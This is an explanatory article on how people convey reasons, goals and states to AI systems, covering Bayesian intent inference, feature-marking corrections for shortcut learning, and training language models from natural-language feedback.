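# How people convey explanations, goals and their own state to AI systems

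## What people need to tell an AI system, and how it can be told

Human-to-AI communication conveys a person's reasons, goals or condition to an AI system, which may be a chatbot, a robot, a driving aid or military planning software. Most researchers who study people and AI working together have instead looked at how a machine can make its workings clear to its users. But anyone who gives a machine a task has information the machine lacks, and their instructions seldom include all of it.

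A driver using a route planner on a winter evening says, "Avoid the bridge." That is an instruction, and the planner could follow it exactly with a route that crosses a different bridge two kilometres upstream. If the driver adds "it ices over", that is an explanation, a person's account of why they judged, chose or corrected something, given so that the AI can use it. The explanation rules out the upstream bridge too, but in July it would rule out neither. "I must reach the pharmacy before it closes" is a goal, the outcome the driver wants as distinct from the instruction they give. A goal can conflict with an instruction. If every route without a bridge arrives after closing time, there is reason for the planner to offer the driver a choice between risking the ice and trying another pharmacy. The driver has also been awake for twenty hours. That is a state, a temporary condition that affects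 how a person works, such as workload, attention, stress or fatigue. The driver has not mentioned it and might deny it if asked, but it affects whether a dark, winding detour is a good idea.

These messages go out of date at different speeds. The exhaustion ends after a night's sleep and the errand at closing time, but the remark about ice holds every winter. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) describe a personal assistant that organises someone's week and similarly has to tell lasting preferences from temporary constraints. They also warn against treating all feedback alike. A correction may concern one action, a wrong guess about the goal, a general preference, or the limits of the help a person will accept.

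The driver's remarks are explicit signals, which a person gives in order to inform the AI, for example by speaking or marking an image. Implicit signals are those the AI picks up from a person who is not trying to inform it, such as drooping eyelids, a car drifting in its lane, heart rate, gaze and ordinary behaviour. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe people as "leaking" information. In their example, a household robot can infer from shoes lined up at an entrance that someone wants them that way, because someone took the trouble to arrange them. Either kind of signal can convey a goal or a state. The driver can say "I'm exhausted", and can reveal the errand by turning towards the pharmacy. Reasons are harder to convey implicitly, because one action usually fits several of them.

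### Where the question came from

In *Being Transparent about Transparency* (2013), Lyons, then at the US Air Force's research office, separated two kinds of transparency, a distinction later military researchers took up. In "robot-to-human" transparency, a robot shows people information about its purpose, task, analysis and surroundings, and in "robot-of-human" transparency, it shows them the information it has about them. That information comes from two models. A teamwork model covers who is responsible for which task and how much the robot may do unasked. A human state model covers the person's cognitive, emotional and physical condition, and the robot's response depends on that condition. A robot that detects overload might recommend taking on more of the work itself. If it detects signs of frustration or fear, it might ask whether the person needs help. If it detects fatigue, it might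 sound an alert or even take control, as carmakers were already trying to make cars do for drowsy drivers. Lyons proposed this approach but did not test whether people work better with a robot built this way.

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory started with a model of what an agent (software that acts with some independence) should show its operator: what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) extended the model to cover communication in both directions, arguing that an agent could not improve its plans "unless it understood the human's intent, constraints, and overall objective". In one of their examples, an agent announces that it has planned around three constraints. The operator has read intelligence reports that the agent cannot access,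 so she knows that one constraint no longer matters and tells the agent to ignore it. Chen and colleagues called this the human's "privileged loop" into the agent's decisions.

*Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the value of the loop with a ground robot that has orders to watch a bridge and is running late. The operator can send a drone instead, which replaces one plan, or raise the weight the agent gives to timeliness and let it plan again, which changes the agent's priorities. The paper also shows how much an order leaves out. "Put a glass of water down" does not mean drop it, or even put it on the floor, and a human helper would look for a table without asking.

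The arguments for this were stronger than the experimental evidence. The experiments that Chen and colleagues reviewed measured how people benefit when an agent is more transparent to them. In one, participants monitored a simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for an infantry squad. They understood its reasoning better, and trusted it more, when its display showed predictions as well as reasons. Controls that would let people send changes back to the mule were planned but not yet built. Holder, Huang and colleagues later remarked in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* that far fewer studies had examined transparency from users to the AI than from the AI to users.

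The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) set out a research agenda to address this gap. Its chapter *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* notes that NASA researchers had already made two-way communication about "mission goals and rationale" a tenet of teams that mix people and autonomous systems. The chapter on transparency is almost entirely about what AI systems should reveal to people, but Objective 5-4 includes a one-sentence call for research on whether making the human teammate transparent to the AI helps the two perform better together.

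Objective 5-9, "Machine Benefits from Human Explanations", is about people explaining their own goals, intentions or behaviour to guide what an AI teammate does later. The committee called this an "understudied approach". It thought people could give such explanations fairly easily in natural language, and that these might work better than existing channels, such as the slider bars with which users adjust an algorithm's weights (a footnote calls them "currently fairly ubiquitous"). But it cautioned that people have limited ability to inspect their own reasoning and are not always willing to give accurate reasons. The driver who says "it ices over" may simply dislike heights. In its list of open problems, the committee wrote that the benefits of human explanations to an AI "have not yet been established". Theories of teamwork implied that the approach would be useful somewhere, but experiments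 with whole teams would be needed to determine whether it was feasible or widely useful.

The committee also observed, elsewhere in the chapter, that people generally cannot give or take in long explanations when their workload is high. They are therefore likely to lose the best way of conveying reasons just when the work gets difficult, which is a major reason to infer a person's state from implicit signals.

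The committee's "if" about natural language no longer applies, because people now routinely explain themselves to AI systems in ordinary sentences. Some developers do so deliberately. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a long document that gives reasons for most of its rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith say they think a few well-understood rules, together with good judgment, carry over to new situations better than "unexplained constraints" do. A model that learns always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even where this does not serve the person, might conclude that it is the kind of entity that puts protecting itself first. They present this as their current understanding, which leaves open how much of the benefit comes from explaining the rules.

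Other systems still have no way to represent such information. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026; XAI is short for explainable AI), people who worked with an AI teammate wanted to give explanations as well as receive them. But the agent had no model of the person and registered their position only as part of the room's geometry.

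### How an AI system can hold a guess and revise it

No sensor records a reason, a goal or a state directly. What reaches the AI is a signal, and several different hidden facts could have produced it. The usual formal treatment gives the AI a probability for each possibility and revises those probabilities whenever a signal arrives. Bayes' rule specifies the revision:

$$P(h \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(s \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

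Here $h$ is a hypothesis about the person and $s$ is the signal. The prior, $P(h)$, is the probability of the hypothesis before the signal. The likelihood, $P(s \mid h)$, is the probability of the signal if the hypothesis were true. The posterior, $P(h \mid s)$, is the probability of the hypothesis after the signal. The sum in the denominator only makes the posteriors add up to one.

Suppose the driver has said only "avoid the bridge", and the planner assigns a 30% probability to ice as the reason and 70% to roadworks on that one bridge. The driver then steers around a second bridge. Suppose a driver worried about ice would do this 80% of the time, and a driver avoiding roadworks 10% of the time. The products are $0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$ and $0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.07$, so the probability of ice rises to $0.24/0.31$, or about 77%. The driver then says "it ices over". If drivers worried about ice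 say this half the time, and drivers avoiding roadworks say it 1% of the time, the probability of ice rises above 99%. The same calculation works for implicit evidence, like the detour, and explicit evidence, like the remark. The remark is stronger evidence because it is 50 times as likely from a driver worried about ice as from one avoiding roadworks, while the detour is only 8 times as likely.

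The calculation is only as reliable as its likelihoods and its list of possible reasons. Some drivers avoid a bridge because they need petrol, and a planner whose likelihoods leave this out will overestimate the probability of ice. It is worse if a reason is missing from the list, because its probability is zero and stays zero whatever the driver does or says. Mirsky and colleagues count it as an open problem for an agent to recognise when its own representation cannot express what a person is trying to teach it.

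Jeon and colleagues derive the likelihoods from one assumption, that people choose more or less sensibly given what they want. A reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or behaviour, represents what the person wants. If the person picks option $c$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$, and $\psi(c)$ is the robot behaviour that the option stands for, then

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c')))}$$

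where $r$ is the reward function and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options one point apart, $\beta = 1$ means that the person chooses the better one 73% of the time, $\beta = 3$ means 95%, and $\beta = 0$ is a coin toss. This likelihood goes straight into Bayes' rule, with reward functions as the hypotheses.

The hard part of inferring what people want from what they do is specifying what else they could have done. Someone who presses a robot's off switch could have let it carry on, so pressing the switch is evidence that they prefer the robot to stop there rather than finish what it was doing. Jeon and colleagues interpret spoken sentences, demonstrations and a shove to a robot's arm in the same way. They acknowledge that designers may get the set of options wrong, and that the robot may then draw worse conclusions about what the person wants.

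In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) combine explicit instructions and implicit evidence from actions in a single calculation. In a maze of locked doors and coloured keys, a robot helps a human reach one of four gems. For each gem, the program multiplies its prior probability by the probability of the human's opening instruction and of every move since, assuming a sensible plan for reaching that gem. "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" does not name a gem, but it is more likely under some plans than others. The researchers showed animations of these teams to 120 people, half of whom also saw the instruction, and asked which gem the team was after. The program's estimates closely matched the human judgments (a correlation of 0.96). An instruction made the inference faster and less uncertain, and later moves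 resolved the remaining ambiguity. The test conditions were favourable, with four known goals and scripted teams that mostly acted efficiently.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, come with no such table of hypotheses. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether they behave as if they had one. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and then learned which flight the user preferred. The model was not shown the user's reward function, a set of preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly was correct 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. The best of the eight language models was correct 58% of the time after five rounds, and most barely improved after the first. According to Google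 Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without special training often fall back on rules of thumb, such as assuming that everybody wants the cheapest option.

Training, which adjusts a model's internal weights to bring its outputs closer to the ones its trainers want, improved the results, but the size of the gain depended on what the models learned to reproduce. Qiu and colleagues trained three of the smaller models on the users' actual choices, and the models' accuracy after five rounds was 53% to 62%. Copies trained on the Bayesian program's guesses, including the wrong ones, reached 68% to 76%. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined these models' internal activity. They found that the model trained on users' actual choices held more information about the user's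 preferences than it used in its recommendations, so information that reaches an AI system does not necessarily affect what the system does.

Those were small models. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models revise their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' rule. *BayesBench* (2026) tested seven openly available models. The larger ones identified types of user more accurately, but they could also overreact to evidence. Models that took part in a conversation leaned towards the user more than models that only observed the same evidence. In the games of *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models' revisions were roughly Bayesian at first but became less so as play went on.

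One remedy is to write the hypotheses down. Mirsky and colleagues favour a design in which the language model proposes interpretations of a person while a separate, explicit record keeps the evidence and uncertainty for each. *HyperTrace* (2026) takes a similar approach, writing hypotheses as plain sentences, such as that the user prefers concise implementation details. For each hypothesis, the language model scores the candidate replies as a user who fits that description would. A fixed formula then gives more weight to the hypotheses that best predicted the reply the user actually chose. *HyperTrace* also keeps plausible alternatives in case the first guess was wrong. Greetings and typos are a problem for any such scheme because they arrive like every other message but carry no reliable evidence about what the person prefers.

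## Explaining by marking which features should count

People often know that something should not affect a decision, even when they cannot say exactly what should. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, trained a neural network to sort photographs into horses, cats, birds, buses and dogs. Only horse pictures had their source printed in the lower left corner, and the network learned to use this text as a sign of a horse. It classified those pictures correctly, but the text would not help it recognize a horse in a picture without it.

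Correcting the network's answers does not help, because they are already correct. Networks like this learn from labels, the answers people attach to examples, and training lowers a score called the loss. For one picture the loss is usually $-\log \hat{y}$, where $\hat{y}$ is the probability the network assigned to the correct label. At 99% for "horse" the loss is 0.01, whether the 99% came from the animal or from the caption. Confirming "horse" for this picture therefore changes almost nothing, and training on more captioned horses would only reinforce the shortcut.

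Researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a case where it could have been dangerous, in a model meant to help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to treat first. The model learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk, which was true in the records because hospitals had given asthmatic patients better care. The labels were accurate, but a hospital that followed the model would have given some of its most vulnerable patients lower priority.

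The model lacked information about which features should count. A feature is a measurable aspect of an input or of behaviour that a model can use, such as a word, an image region or a diagnosis of asthma.

### The correction loop

In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) proposed a way to collect this information called explanatory interactive learning. It extends active learning, in which a program picks the unlabelled examples that would improve it most, usually ones it predicts with low confidence, and a person labels them. Teso and Kersting's program also shows its prediction for each example and the parts of the example that the prediction relied on. The person checks both and responds, the program retrains, and the cycle repeats until the model is good enough or the person has answered the maximum number of questions.

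The program uses a tool called LIME to find the parts that mattered. LIME makes many altered copies of the example, with some words or image regions missing, and records how the prediction changes. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results and shows the person the parts with the largest weights as the explanation.

If the prediction and the displayed explanation are both right, the person has nothing to do. If the prediction is wrong, they supply only the correct label and do not correct the explanation. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, they mark the parts that should not have counted, such as the caption under the horse. Ordinary active learning misses this last case because the person never sees what the prediction relied on.

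In the first few rounds, the model has learned so little that its explanations may be arbitrary. Teso and Kersting warn that these explanations could draw people's attention to irrelevant details, and suggest showing none until the model has had some training.

### Turning marks into training

Teso and Kersting turn the marks into extra training examples, which they call counterexamples. For each marked part, the program makes several copies of the example, changes that part and keeps the label. For the horse picture, it might add three copies, still labeled "horse", with random pixels where the caption was. With $c$ copies for each of $m$ marked parts, one response from the person adds $c \times m$ examples.

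To see why this works, suppose a classifier computes a score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ measures the shape of the animal and $x_2$ the darkness of the corner with the caption. Two copies of an image that differ only in that corner get scores that differ by $w_2$ times the difference in $x_2$. Both copies have the same label, so a classifier with a large $w_2$ will misclassify some copies, and training pushes $w_2$ towards zero.

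Teso and Kersting let the program replace the marked part with random values, an alternative value, or whatever appears there in other examples of the same class. The last option would work badly for the horses, because other horse pictures are likely to have captions there too.

Counterexamples suit any kind of model, since they change only the data. Ross and colleagues had earlier put the marks into the loss itself. Their method needs a model whose output varies smoothly with its input, so that it is possible to calculate the gradient, meaning how fast the output changes as one feature changes. The loss then penalises large gradients on marked features:

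$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\, g_{nd}^2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2, \qquad g_{nd} = \sum_k \frac{\partial \log \hat{y}_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}$$

Ross and colleagues call the first term "right answers" and the second "right reasons". The index $n$ runs over the examples, $k$ over the classes and $d$ over the features. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability. The gradient $g_{nd}$ is the rate at which the sum of the log-probabilities over the classes changes with feature $d$ of example $n$. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the person marked that feature as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so examples without marks add nothing to the second term. The third term is a standard penalty that keeps the model's internal weights $\theta_i$ small. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set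 the strength of the second and third terms.

The simplest model to try this on is a logistic one, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability $p$ for one class and $1-p$ for the other. Let the marked feature have weight $w$. As the feature increases, $\log p$ changes at the rate $(1-p)w$ and $\log(1-p)$ at the rate $-pw$. These add up to $(1-2p)w$, so the penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda_1$, is

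$$\big((1-2p)\,w\big)^2.$$

At $p = 0.9$ the penalty is 5.76 for a weight of 3 and 0.16 for a weight of 0.5, so shrinking the weight lowers the loss. At $p = 0.5$, however, the two rates cancel and the penalty is zero for any weight, even though a change in the feature moves the probability most at that point.

Training can therefore also lower the penalty while still using the feature, by making the predictions less confident. With the weight still at 3, moving $p$ from 0.9 to 0.6 cuts the penalty from 5.76 to 0.36. The "right answers" term counteracts this, since it falls as the model becomes more confident in the correct label. The correction loop is also affected, because active learning tends to pick examples the model is unsure about. In a two-class logistic model, a mark on such an example does almost nothing until training on the label has moved the prediction away from 0.5.

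Developers usually set the balance between such terms by checking accuracy on examples they held back from training, but that fails here because those examples contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the "right answers" and "right reasons" terms are about equal. In their tests, a value ten times too high or too low made little difference, but when $\lambda_1$ was far too high, the model did no better than guessing.

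They penalised irrelevant features rather than rewarding relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient on a relevant feature should be, and for clear-cut examples it should often be small. They chose a penalty over deleting the marked features because people's marks may be imprecise.

To test the method, they added a shortcut to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each training image had a small grey square in one corner whose shade indicated the digit. In the test images, the shade was random. Without marks, the network was correct on 99.6% of the training images but only 55% of the test images. With the squares marked, it matched the 96% that the same network scored on ordinary MNIST.

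Schramowski and colleagues compared both methods on a similar dataset made from pictures of clothing. A network without corrections scored 48% on the test images. One counterexample per training image raised this to 82%, and three raised it to 85%, the same score as with the gradient penalty. A program marked the squares using their exact positions, so these results are for perfect marks. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reported a training procedure that beat a gradient penalty on all three of its datasets with strong shortcuts.

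### A test on diseased leaves

The main experiment by Schramowski and colleagues had an accidental shortcut. Plant scientists had infected sugar beet with a fungus that causes leaf spot, cut discs from the leaves, laid them on agar (a nutrient jelly) and photographed them over five days. This gave 2,410 samples, 504 healthy and 1,906 infected. The images were hyperspectral, meaning they recorded many more wavelengths than a colour photograph.

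A network distinguished healthy leaves from infected ones with 99% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes. The researchers were suspicious because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots, so they made heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction. The network relied on the leaf for healthy samples but on the agar for infected ones, even when the leaf had spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently.

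A plant physiologist examined the heatmaps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. From that one judgment, the team could mark everything except the leaf in every image. They retrained the network with a version of Ross and colleagues' penalty, applied to a coarse map of image regions inside the network rather than to single pixels. Balanced accuracy fell to 95%, and the heatmaps now centred on the leaf and often on the spots.

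The team had chosen $\lambda_1$ by inspecting the heatmaps, so the improved heatmaps are weak evidence that the method worked. A better test was to replace the agar background in the test images. When the new background was the average colour of the non-leaf areas, the original network scored 81% and the corrected one 87%. When it was the average colour of whole images, the original network scored 50%, which is no better than chance, and the corrected one 82%.

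The same procedure failed on ordinary colour versions of the images. The network still relied partly on the background at every value of $\lambda_1$ the team tried, from 0.1 to 1,000. The hyperspectral network could switch to wavelengths that colour photographs do not record, but the colour network probably had too little other information to use. Marks that rule out misleading features cannot supply useful ones that are missing from the data.

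### Reasons that are not places in an image

The caption and the agar each occupied their own part of the picture, but many features that mislead a model do not. To study such cases, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, built CLEVR-Hans, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of simple objects. In its three-class version, scenes in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is grey in every training image but can be any colour in the test images. A person can't convey that the cube matters but its colour doesn't by marking pixels, because the cube's shape and colour occupy the same pixels.

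An ordinary image network scored over 99% on held-back images with the grey cubes and 70.3% on the test images. Marks showing which objects were relevant raised the test score only to 70.8%, although the heatmaps improved. (In a seven-class version the same kind of marks did help, raising the score from 84.5% to 89.3%.)

Stammer and colleagues then used a two-part system. The first part turns a scene into a table listing each object's shape, size, colour and material, and the second predicts the class from the table. People can mark entries in the table, so they can point to colour directly. The system scored 81.7% on the three-class test before any correction and 91.3% with feedback. But the feedback came from a simulated user that supplied the true rule for each class, which is close to giving the system the answers.

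They also tried applying the single rule "never use grey" to all classes at once, which is much closer to what a person might say. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53% to 84%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the classes were equally large, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. A correction that is valid for every class can still lower accuracy on classes where the model did not need it, although the results varied a good deal between training runs.

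Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Talking Back*, ask what else people might want to tell a model about its features, and describe several kinds of explanation:

- **Hard constraints** require the model to use a feature for a given case. They can be exact ("age is at least 18"), approximate ("age is large"), or leave the details open ("age must be used").
- **Importance weights** say how much each feature contributed. A doctor might give a raised white blood cell count 0.8, fever 0.4 and the patient's history 0.2.
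- **Intermediate concepts** are terms the expert uses that do not appear in the data, such as "irregular heart rhythm" for a pattern in a heart trace.

They also include free text, which can introduce all of these and more.

A doctor who marked asthma as irrelevant in the pneumonia model would stop the model from treating it as protective, but the mark would be false, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The doctor needs to say whether asthma should raise or lower the predicted risk. Ross and colleagues listed specifying a feature's direction as a possible extension of their method.

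Dix and colleagues sketch how a model could use each kind, but report no experiments. A decision tree, which classifies through a series of tests, could be required to test the named features before it classifies that case. In a neural network, importance weights could control how strongly different connections change during training. For an intermediate concept, developers could reserve one internal unit and set it to the expert's value whenever the expert has given one.

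Dix and colleagues point out that people's reasons are often local to a case. An appointments panel may choose one candidate for a doctorate and many publications, and the next for industrial experience and large grants. Both explanations can be honest, but a model that treats either as a general rule will misjudge the other candidate. They suggest grouping cases by the reasons people gave, so that the model can learn more than one valid way to decide.

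### How well people can mark

Programs made most of the marks in these experiments, but Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) tested 713 people in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*. Participants saw heavily blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. In one experiment, 60% of the boxes were correct overall, but most of the errors came early for some participants and late for others.

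Pesenti and colleagues tested whether early errors would lower people's opinion of the classifier and make their corrections worse. The effects were small and inconsistent, and the corrections were generally good. This is encouraging, but finding a face is far easier than judging why a leaf looks diseased, and there was no real classifier, so no model learned from the corrections. Pesenti and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues in which letting people correct a model lowered their trust in it.

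Lower trust may be reasonable when the corrections reveal bad reasons. In a separate study, Schramowski and colleagues showed 106 people a simulated AI whose predictions improved until they were all correct. Participants who saw no explanations came to trust that the AI had learned the right rule, but those shown explanations that settled on a wrong rule did not, even when every prediction was correct.

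The amount of marking people must do depends on how much each mark affects training. In an artificial dataset with two equally valid rules, Ross and colleagues had to mark about 1,000 examples, 5% of the total, to switch a network from one rule to the other. When every batch of training data included marked examples, 50 were enough. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) reduces the work for each image. Its system generates an altered version of an image, and the person only accepts or rejects it as a training example. The study also includes a "random teacher" that accepts and rejects by chance, to check that any improvement comes from the judgments and not just from the extra images.

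Good marks can also reduce the number of examples a network needs. On the same artificial dataset, marking everything except the four corner pixels as irrelevant let the network reach 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without marks. But marking the corners as irrelevant, which ruled out the easier of the two valid rules, made the network perform worse until it had enough data to learn the harder one. An expert who wrongly rules out a useful feature could harm performance in the same way.

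Experts may well be wrong or unsure. Nobody could mark the diseased part of an infected leaf that looks healthy, though the physiologist could still rule out the agar. When nobody can rule out any features, Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of models, each penalised for relying on the features that the earlier ones used most. An expert can then inspect the models and choose one. On the digits with grey squares, the second model matched the accuracy on ordinary digits, without any marks from a person.

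### Whether the model's reasons really change

The approach assumes that the displayed explanation is accurate. In *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge*, Beckh, Müller and colleagues (2021) point out that there is usually no way to check this directly, because it would require already knowing how the model decides. *Right for Better Reasons* objects that Ross and colleagues' penalty relies on gradients, which are only an approximation.

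A penalty can make the problem worse, because training may change the explanation without changing the decision. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) found this in a language model trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The training data included rationales, the words that justify each label. An extra term in the loss rewarded the model when its top-layer attention, the weights that determine how it combines words, matched the rationales.

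The match is the chance that a word in the rationale ranks above a word outside it. When words were ranked by the top layer's attention, the match rose from 36% to 79%. When they were ranked by a technique that traces each word's contribution through all the layers, it stayed at 58%, because the lower layers were still mixing in other words before the top layer applied its attention. Someone looking only at the attention weights would have concluded that the model had learned the human reasons.

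When Ferreira and colleagues used a penalty that covered all the layers and forced a close match, the model relied more on the rationale words but became worse at classifying reviews, both those like its training data and four sets from other sources. The weaker, top-layer version did slightly better on average on those other sources, mainly because fewer training runs turned out badly. These results do not support the usual argument for human rationales, that they help a model cope with unfamiliar data by making it use the right words. The study covered one model and one task.

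Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, ran a broader test, with four models and 14 versions of tasks such as detecting hate speech and recognising arguments. Training on highlighted words improved the average score in only six to eight of the 14, depending on the model. The strongest support for rationales came from a test in which models learned to recognise arguments on some topics and then had to recognise them on others. An older model called BERT improved by 14% on the new topics, compared with 1% on familiar ones. The other three models showed no reliable gain on the new topics. All four are very small by current standards, with 110 to 160 million parameters (adjustable internal weights), so the results are weak evidence of how today's large models would respond.

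Kamp and colleagues also compared two ways of combining marks from several people who had highlighted the same hate speech. Models usually learned more from all the words anyone had marked than from only the words everyone had marked. The words people disagreed about still carried useful information, which a single cautious annotator might have left out.

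## Explaining in ordinary language

A highlight shows where someone found a problem but not what the problem is. In an example adapted from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), someone asks a chatbot for a message to a friend who has lost his job, and the draft includes "everything happens for a reason". The person could highlight the phrase or give the draft 3 out of 10, but a draft that was too long might get the same score. If they instead write, "'Everything happens for a reason' makes light of what he's going through," they identify the phrase and give a reason that also rules out phrases the draft doesn't contain, such as "every cloud has a silver lining".

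The difference matters most when a model usually fails. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts at a task, each attempt earns a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. If the reward is only pass or fail, and the model passes with probability $p$, one reward carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. That is one bit when $p = 0.5$ but only 0.08 bits when $p = 0.01$. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples a group of attempts at the same task and, in its simplest form, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's own. If the model passes 1% of the time, all the attempts in a group of eight will fail 92% of the time. Every difference is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. A sentence about any one of the failures might still show what to change.

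Developers can keep that sentence in the model's input, use it to get a revised answer, condition the model on it during training, or reduce it to a number. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, sort training methods by how much of the wording they preserve.

### Keeping the words

The simplest option is to leave the criticism in the conversation. The model can then drop the offending phrase from the next draft, and the full objection is still there if the person later asks for a card for a sick colleague. But the model's weights have not changed, so a new conversation starts without the criticism.

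Some systems therefore save feedback in a memory. Tayal and colleagues describe Reflexion, which stores feedback as raw text, and ExpeL, which compares successes with failures and stores general lessons. A general lesson is easier to reuse but may leave out the reason for the feedback. For example, the lesson "Avoid clichés when consoling people" would permit an original sentence that makes light of losing a job. Raw text keeps the reason, but the system has to find the right note among a growing number. Tayal and colleagues also warn that mistaken or outdated notes can keep causing errors, and that attackers can plant false ones.

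Developers can also put explanations into a prompt, next to solved examples. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) tested this with four models and six tasks in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*. Each prompt contained six problems that the model had got wrong, with the correct answers and, in some versions, an explanation of each answer. The explanations came from people, from the tested model itself, or from a separate model (GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini). Only two of the tasks had explanations written by people: ECQA, which consists of common-sense questions, and e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

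With randomly chosen examples, the human explanations made almost no difference. Average accuracy on ECQA was 77.3% with them and 79.1% with examples alone, and on e-SNLI 72.6% and 72.4%. Explanations by a separate model helped much more on two other tasks, raising accuracy from 58.7% to as much as 81.4% at spotting sarcasm and from 67.1% to as much as 91.6% at evaluating logical expressions. But telling the models to reason step by step, with no examples, already gave 75.2% and 80.6% on these tasks, so much of the benefit may have come from reasoning before answering. On school mathematics problems, step-by-step reasoning beat every kind of explained example. The tested models' own explanations were the least dependable, doing worse than examples alone on four of the six tasks.

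Dhaini and colleagues also attached explanations to the wrong examples. With human explanations, this lowered scores by about 11 percentage points on e-SNLI compared with correctly matched explanations, but did not lower them on ECQA. The models therefore seem to have made little use of the content of the explanations on ECQA. The four models are weak by current standards. The explanations also supported answers already in the prompt, so they probably had less to add than criticism of a bad draft would.

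### Turning criticism into a better answer

Early researchers had to translate explanations into a form a model could learn from. Hancock and colleagues (2018) asked people to explain their labels in sentences, which a parser converted into rules that could label more examples. This works for reasons a program can check, such as whether a certain word appears, but not for reasons like "makes light of what he's going through."

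By 2022 language models could act on such a sentence directly. Scheurer and colleagues (2022–23) had a model revise its answers in response to people's written criticism, then fine-tuned a model on the revisions. The training data for the job-loss message would contain the request and a new draft, perhaps "I'm so sorry about the job. Coffee this week?", but not the objection that led to the revision. A model trained on this example might learn not to belittle someone's trouble, or it might just learn to write shorter messages.

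Chatbot users give a lot of feedback in ordinary language without being asked. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to classify the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of messages, users tried again and gave feedback, such as a correction or a clarification. Only about 1% were praise. For each piece of feedback, a model rewrote the answer the user was responding to. Training then raised the probability of the rewrite relative to the original.

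The feedback came from real users and was often poor. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that a separate reward model scored below the original, and they found this kind of filtering essential. The trained model was better than their baselines at following instructions and suiting individual users. In a second test, the method raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the feedback came from simulated users, who might say, for example, that step 3 seemed to contain an error.

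### Reinforcement learning from text feedback

Language models can often fix an answer once someone points out the fault, but users would rather have a good answer the first time. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed two ways to train models to give good first answers in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. In both, criticism is available only during training, and the model is tested on a single attempt without it.

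In the first method, self-distillation, the model answers a question $x_0$, a critic comments on the answer, and the model writes a revised answer $y_1$ with the comment in its prompt. Training then treats the revised answer as a response to the original question alone. It changes the model's weights in proportion to

$$\big(R(y_1) - \bar{R}_0\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x_0)$$

where $R(y_1)$ is the reward for the revised answer and $\bar{R}_0$ is the average reward of the group's first answers. The probability $\pi(y_1 \mid x_0)$ is the one the model gives to the revised answer without the comment, and the gradient $\nabla$ is the direction in which the weights must move to raise its logarithm fastest.

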